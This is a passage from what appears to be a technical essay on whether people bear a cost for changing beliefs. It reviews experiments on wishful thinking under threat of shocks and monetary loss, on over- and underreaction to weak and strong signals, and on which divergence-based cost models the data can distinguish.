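but the function contains q, so it changes whenever the prior does. As a result, the price can depend on whether the agent buys in steps. With both weights equal to ½, the test that moves 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 costs 1.758 at once. The two-step version costs 0.339 for the first test and 1.569 for the second, or 1.908 in total. The additivity axiom doesn't prevent this, because it covers two tests chosen in advance, and here the second test depends on the first result. The laboratory charges every patient the same for that second test, even though the first result has made one of the states more likely.

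## Do people behave as if changing a belief had such a cost?

If people incur a cost for changing or distorting a belief, that cost should affect the beliefs they report. Someone who wants a state to be true should distort their belief more when more is at stake, while someone who has no stake but dislikes changing their mind should update less than Bayes' rule implies. Experimenters have looked for both effects.

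### Guessing under threat

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory completed 216 trials each. In each trial, a striped pattern flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and the participant had to say whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in one of these directions, the participant had a one-in-three chance of getting a mild electric shock in the seconds after answering; otherwise there was no shock. The answer had no effect on the shock, and accurate answers could earn a bonus, so participants did best by reporting what they saw.

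Participants correctly identified 72.3% of the safe patterns but only 68.6% of the threatening ones. Engelmann and colleagues measure wishful thinking by this gap, which is 4.1 percentage points in their regression. A general leaning towards "left" or "right" can't explain it, because the direction of the threatening tilt changed during the experiment. The later experiments were online and used monetary losses instead of shocks.

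| Experiment | People | Task | Threat | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one pattern | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one pattern | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patterns | Losing £1 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 407 | Majority colour of 100 dots | Losing £1 | 8.5 |
| 5, loss frame | 300 | Tilt of one pattern | Losing £0.50 | 14 |
| 5, gain frame | 300 | Tilt of one pattern | Not gaining £0.50 | −5 |

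The threat of losing money made people more accurate when the comforting answer was true. A bias towards that answer would have this effect, but fear that simply made people see less clearly would not. In a draft of the same paper, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2022) compare the loss trials of Experiment 2 with neutral trials in which nobody could lose money. Accuracy was 60.3% for threatening patterns, 71.2% for neutral ones and 77.0% for safe ones. The gap did not depend on a belief that answers could influence the losses, since it was 8.3 points both among the 77% of people who later identified the cause of the losses correctly and among the rest.

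The fifth experiment changed only the description of the payments. One group started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever the bad pattern appeared, while the other started with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever the good one did. Over 32 trials, both groups could expect £8. The gap was 14 points in the loss frame and −5 in the gain frame. A cost that depends only on beliefs is the same in both frames, so the difference must come from the benefit of changing the belief. Engelmann and colleagues think that anxiety about losses drives wishful thinking more strongly than hope of gains. They also suggest that some people in the gain frame hedged by guessing "no gain", so that they would at least earn the accuracy bonus if they were right. The reversed gap was small and not significant among people who described themselves as risk-loving, which fits this explanation.

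Another result distinguishes distorted beliefs from selective attention. If people only chose how carefully to look and then applied Bayes' rule, their beliefs would still average to the prior. In Experiment 1, participants also stated their confidence. The threatening pattern appeared in half the trials, but they gave it an average probability of 48.6%, significantly below 50%. A cost of learning like those in the previous section can't explain this on its own.

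### Does one penalty weight fit?

Engelmann and colleagues model the distortion with a quadratic cost, λ·(p − q)², where q is the participant's undistorted probability for one of the tilts and p is the probability they adopt. This is squared distance with θ = λ/2. The accuracy bonus M adds a penalty of the same shape, because a participant who reports p instead of q expects to lose ½·M·(p − q)². The predicted gap between beliefs about safe and threatening patterns is then

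2a/(M + 2λ)

where a is how much worse it feels to be sure of the threatening pattern than of the safe one. The gap should therefore grow with the threat and shrink with the bonus. It should also shrink when the pattern is easier to see, because the model assumes that λ is larger for clearer evidence.

Clarity had the predicted effect in the first four experiments. In Experiment 1, the gap was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 for the medium and easy ones. But a fixed penalty weight may be enough to explain this. When people must choose "left" or "right", a small distortion changes the answer only if the undistorted belief is close to even odds, which happens more often with hard patterns. The experimenters chose the three levels of difficulty to produce accuracies of about 60%, 70% and 80%. Suppose the visual evidence follows a normal distribution, and the wish always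 multiplies the odds of the safe tilt by 1.054, as an exponential tilt with a fixed θ would. The gaps would then be 8.0, 3.5 and 1.7 points. The multiplier was chosen to match the first gap, but the other two are also reasonably close to the data.

Multiplying the bonus by 20 to 200 made no significant difference to the overall gap in any of the four experiments. In Experiment 2, the gap was 16.6 points with a bonus of £0.10 and 17.0 with a bonus of £8. People did notice the bonus, since they took longer to answer and reported concentrating more. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that self-deception doesn't respond to material costs at the margin. This counts against theories in which bad decisions are the only cost of optimism. It is weaker evidence against a mental cost, because the experimenters paid for only one randomly chosen trial at each bonus level. In Experiment 1, a bonus of €20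 was therefore worth about 19 cents per trial. If 2λ is €2, the model predicts that raising the bonus from €1 to €20 reduces the gap by 8%, or a third of a percentage point, which is too small for an experiment with 60 people to detect.

The effect of the loss's size is harder to reconcile with a fixed weight θ. Raising the loss from £0.10 to £5 increased the gap by only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.9. If *a* were proportional to the loss, the predicted gap would be fifty times as large. But anxiety rose only from 3.39 to 4.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. The loss was also a fifth of the participant's endowment in both conditions, which may have made the two feel more alike than the amounts suggest. If the wish depends on anxiety rather than the amount of money, a fixed θ predicts only a modest increase, which the data don't rule out.

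Engelmann and colleagues propose a different model, in which distortion is free up to a limit and impossible beyond it. This closely resembles Burgh and Melo's all-or-nothing cost, which ignores the size of the stakes. Ten pence had nearly the same effect here as five pounds, which makes such a cost less implausible than it seemed. An experiment with many levels of anxiety, including very low ones, could distinguish this model from one with a smooth cost. As anxiety falls, the gap should shrink towards zero if the cost is smooth, but stay constant until the wish disappears if distortion is free up to a limit.

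Incentives did help some people in the dot task, where participants had up to 40 seconds and could improve their evidence by counting the dots. The 9% who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant wishful thinking, while the 53% who said they never counted were right 73% of the time. Among the 38% who said they sometimes counted, a higher bonus reduced wishful thinking, apparently by leading them to get clearer evidence.

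People also differed consistently. Across people, the gap in one half of the trials correlated with the gap in the other half at around 0.5. A model with one θ for everyone would not capture this difference, though it could also come from how anxious people get.

### Too much from weak signals, too little from strong ones

Most laboratory studies of updating give people no reason to prefer one state over another. They typically find conservatism: people revise their beliefs in the right direction, but by less than Bayes' rule requires. A penalty on change predicts this. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that the standard experiments had used only fairly strong signals. In those experiments, a single signal pointing to one of two states was right at least 60% of the time.

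In their first study, 500 people recruited online saw one card from a deck that was equally likely to be green or purple. One deck had more diamonds and the other had more spades, with the share of diamonds in one equal to the share of spades in the other. Participants then stated the probability that the card came from each deck. The card's suit pointed to the correct deck between 50.5% and 95.3% of the time, depending on the proportions.

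Augenblick and colleagues measure a signal's strength S by how far it moves a Bayesian's log odds. For a card that is right 90% of the time, S is ln 9, or 2.197. On average, participants responded as if the strength were

0.88·S^0.76

This curve gives a belief of 56.5% after a card that was right 55% of the time, but only 83% after one that was right 90% of the time. Participants treated very weak signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong ones as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreacting to underreacting when the card was right about 64% of the time. When the decks were identical and the card carried no information, 96% of answers were exactly 50%, as any cost that is lowest at the reference belief predicts.

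If the agent balances divergence from its prior q against the error in its final belief, no choice of divergence can explain the overreaction. With two states, suppose both costs are convex, one lowest at q and the other at the Bayesian belief b. Going beyond b raises both costs, so the best compromise lies between q and b. Hyland and Albarracin's formula allows overreaction, but it multiplies the strength of every signal by the same ratio, α/θ, where α is the weight on explaining the evidence. To fit the results with cards, this ratio would have to fall from about 2.2 for the weakest signals to 0.7 for the strongest.

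Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people know which way a signal points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so people adjust their estimate of the strength towards a typical value, about 0.58 in this experiment. The curve above is a weighted geometric average of the typical strength (weight 0.24) and the true strength (weight 0.76).

We can still write this as a cost of moving away from a reference point, but the reference point is no longer the prior. A squared penalty on changes in the logarithm of the signal's perceived strength reproduces the fitted curve. The agent is then reluctant to revise their view of the quality of the evidence, rather than their view of which deck the card came from. Relative entropy from 64%, the belief a signal of typical strength would justify, does not reproduce the curve. If we set its weight to fit the strongest cards,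 an agent would move to 56% after a card that warrants 50.5%, whereas the fitted curve gives 51.1%.

A second study, also with 500 people, set the prior probability of the green deck at 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. The pattern was the same. On average, participants gave the prior 98% of its Bayesian weight, although they neglected it somewhat after strong signals. A relative entropy penalty on change leaves the prior at full weight, so this part of the evidence is roughly consistent with such a penalty.

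The third study used basketball instead of cards. Five hundred fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each of a series of made or missed shots, and Augenblick and colleagues compared their answers with estimates from past games. A basket is weak evidence about the result early in a game and much stronger evidence near the end. Fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the appropriate weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it.

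Prices show a similar pattern in betting on about 260,000 sports events and in 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in these markets, but the prices can still be tested because a Bayesian's squared changes in belief must on average equal the fall in uncertainty, as the previous section explained. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and generally too little when it was close, although close to the outcome the movement in options prices sometimes matched the fall in uncertainty. Prices are weaker evidence about individual minds because they also reflect traders' attitudes to risk.

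### Ignoring weak evidence

Julie Drevet, Jan Drugowitsch and Valentin Wyart reported an apparently opposite result in 2022. In their experiments, people judged which category had produced a sequence of noisy images. Their behaviour best fitted a model in which people update their beliefs only after images they consider reliable enough, and discard up to a third of the images.

This rules out a smooth cost but fits either a kinked or a fixed one, which differ in how far a belief moves when the evidence is just above the cutoff. Suppose an agent's starting belief q is even odds, and it chooses the new belief p that minimises the relative entropy of p from the Bayesian belief b, plus 0.3 times the total variation between p and q. Its log odds then move by S − 0.3, or not at all if S is below 0.3. The table compares this agent with one that has the same cutoff but incurs a fixed cost for any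 change.

| Bayesian answer | Kinked cost | Fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52.6% | 60% |
| 80% | 74.8% | 80% |

In the model of Drevet and her co-authors, people either discard an image or use it in full, much as they would under the fixed cost. The researchers attribute this to computational error rather than reluctance to change. Each update adds some error, so skipping weak evidence keeps out more noise than information. In their analysis, discarding images made people's decisions more accurate.

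The card experiments show no such inertia, since nearly everyone moved in the right direction. The task may explain the difference. A person who sees one card and has to state a probability is under some pressure to respond to it, while a person watching a stream of images can ignore one. Augenblick and colleagues say that their theory doesn't apply when people ignore very weak information.

### Relying too little on the prior

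A penalty on change should make people keep old beliefs too long. Meijer, Barumerli and Baumgartner (2025), in *How relevant is the prior?*, find that people in a changing environment instead drop them too soon. They analyse an earlier experiment in which 29 people followed a series of sounds and flashes along an arc. The positions were scattered around a hidden centre, which had a 15% chance of jumping elsewhere at each step. When the series stopped, the participant predicted the next position.

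Suppose four signals since the last jump averaged 0°, and a fifth appears at 10°. If the centre hasn't moved, the best prediction is the average of all five, 2°. If it has just jumped, only the latest signal matters, and the best prediction is 10°. Someone who is 90% sure the centre hasn't moved should predict 2.8°, and someone who is 60% sure should predict 5.2°.

Participants correctly gave their old estimate less weight as the latest signal moved further from it, but they gave it too little weight overall. Meijer and colleagues' best explanation is that participants underestimated how likely the old estimate was to be relevant, as if they overestimated how often the centre jumped. With only 29 participants, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is the opposite of what a penalty on changing beliefs would produce.

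The experiment also shows how easily an observer could mistake a belief about the environment for a cost of changing beliefs. If the participants had underestimated the number of jumps, they would have changed their estimates too little, and the observer might have inferred a large θ. The card experiments avoid this problem because nothing changes between the choice of the deck and the draw.

Whether people underreact or overreact also depends on the question they have to answer. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, review the literature and note that people in experiments mostly underreact when they infer a hidden state, while surveys of economic forecasts mostly show overreaction. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that participants in the same environment underreacted to signals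 when inferring a hidden state and overreacted to the same kind of signals when forecasting future outcomes.

This is hard to explain with a single belief and a single cost. Suppose an outcome is good with probability 0.7 in one state and 0.3 in the other. A signal that should raise the probability of the first state from 0.5 to 0.7 should then raise the forecast probability of a good outcome from 0.5 to 0.58. Someone who underreacts and stops at 0.6 for the state should forecast 0.54, so a forecast above 0.58 can't come from the same belief. Fan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to people using different simplifying rules for the two tasks. We could keep the cost only by letting θ depend on the question, which would give up the link between the two answers.

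### Noise, distrust and forgetting

Conservatism has several other explanations. According to Augenblick and colleagues, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber propose that people know they perceive new information with noise, so they keep their answers closer to the prior. People might also doubt that the cards come from the deck the experimenter describes, or forget some of what they have seen.

These accounts can look alike when an experiment uses only one signal. The next table gives the weight on the signal (the change in log odds divided by the change Bayes' rule requires) for cards of different precision. In the first row, a penalty on change sets the weight at 0.8. In the second, a person thinks there is a 20% chance that the card is meaningless.

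| Account | 55% | 60% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy penalty on change | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Distrust of the source | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Fitted curve for the card experiment | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Distrust explains why people discount strong signals more, because a card that is supposedly almost conclusive can't be more trustworthy than its source. But distrust can't explain a weight above 1. People's rough sense of a signal's strength explains the whole row, and other results support this explanation. The pattern was stronger in people whose weights varied more from question to question and, in the first study, in people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking. It also weakened with practice, which a stable dislike of changing beliefs would give no obvious reason to expect.

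Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, propose a related two-stage model. Because their attention is limited, people first simplify the problem, giving too much weight to its most noticeable features, and then process the information imprecisely. The model predicts overreaction when the environment is complex or the signals are noisy. A fixed penalty weight does not explain why complexity would matter when the prior and the Bayesian answer stay the same.

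If an agent with a relative entropy penalty resets q after each signal, every signal gets the same weight, and several weak cards move the log odds as much as one card of the same total strength. Augenblick and colleagues found that people reacted less to several cards than to one equally informative card. They also mention an experiment by Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis in which people underreacted to strong signals and underreacted even more to retractions of those signals. A constant weight predicts neither result. Forgetting earlier cards might partly explain the first, and an experimenter could check by leaving all the cards on the screen.

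A more direct test would tell participants the Bayesian answer before they report their own, so that they don't have to calculate, remember or judge the strength of a signal. If they still change their beliefs too little, the remaining explanations are reluctance to change and distrust of what they were told. Letting them draw the cards themselves from decks they have inspected would remove much of the distrust. Experimenters could also vary whether participants state a belief before they see the evidence. A penalty on change requires an initial belief, so it should be weaker when people see all the evidence before forming a view.

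### Can the data identify a divergence?

None of these studies fits several divergences to the same belief reports. Most couldn't distinguish them, because guesses between two options reveal little about beliefs far from even odds. The next table shows where the divergences differ. Each column fixes the undistorted probability of a state the agent hopes for. The stake is the same throughout a row, and each cost is scaled so that an agent who starts at 50% moves to 55%.

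| Cost | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 6.0% | 23.4% | 55% | 83.0% | 95.9% |
| Chi-squared | 6.0% | 23.2% | 55% | 83.2% | 96.0% |
| Squared distance | 10% | 25% | 55% | 85% | 100% |
| All-or-nothing | 5.5% | 22% | 55% | 88% | 100% |

An experimenter could distinguish squared distance from relative entropy by asking people about unlikely outcomes they hope for. Distinguishing relative entropy from chi-squared would also require much larger stakes, enough to push people's beliefs close to certainty.

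The confidence reports from Experiment 1, available in Engelmann and colleagues' *Data and Code for “Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking”* (2024), allow a first comparison of squared distance and relative entropy. With a fixed penalty weight, squared distance predicts that the threat shifts average confidence equally for easy and hard patterns. Relative entropy predicts a shift about 1.7 times as large for the hard ones, under the same assumptions about visual evidence as before. In the published analysis, the effects on confidence are similar in size and significance to those on accuracy, which slightly favours relative entropy. But squared distance could also fit if its weight rises with clarity, as in Engelmann and colleagues' model. An experiment would have to vary the stake at each level of clarity to separate the shape of the cost from changes in its weight, and in Experiment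 1 each participant faced only one intended level of pain.
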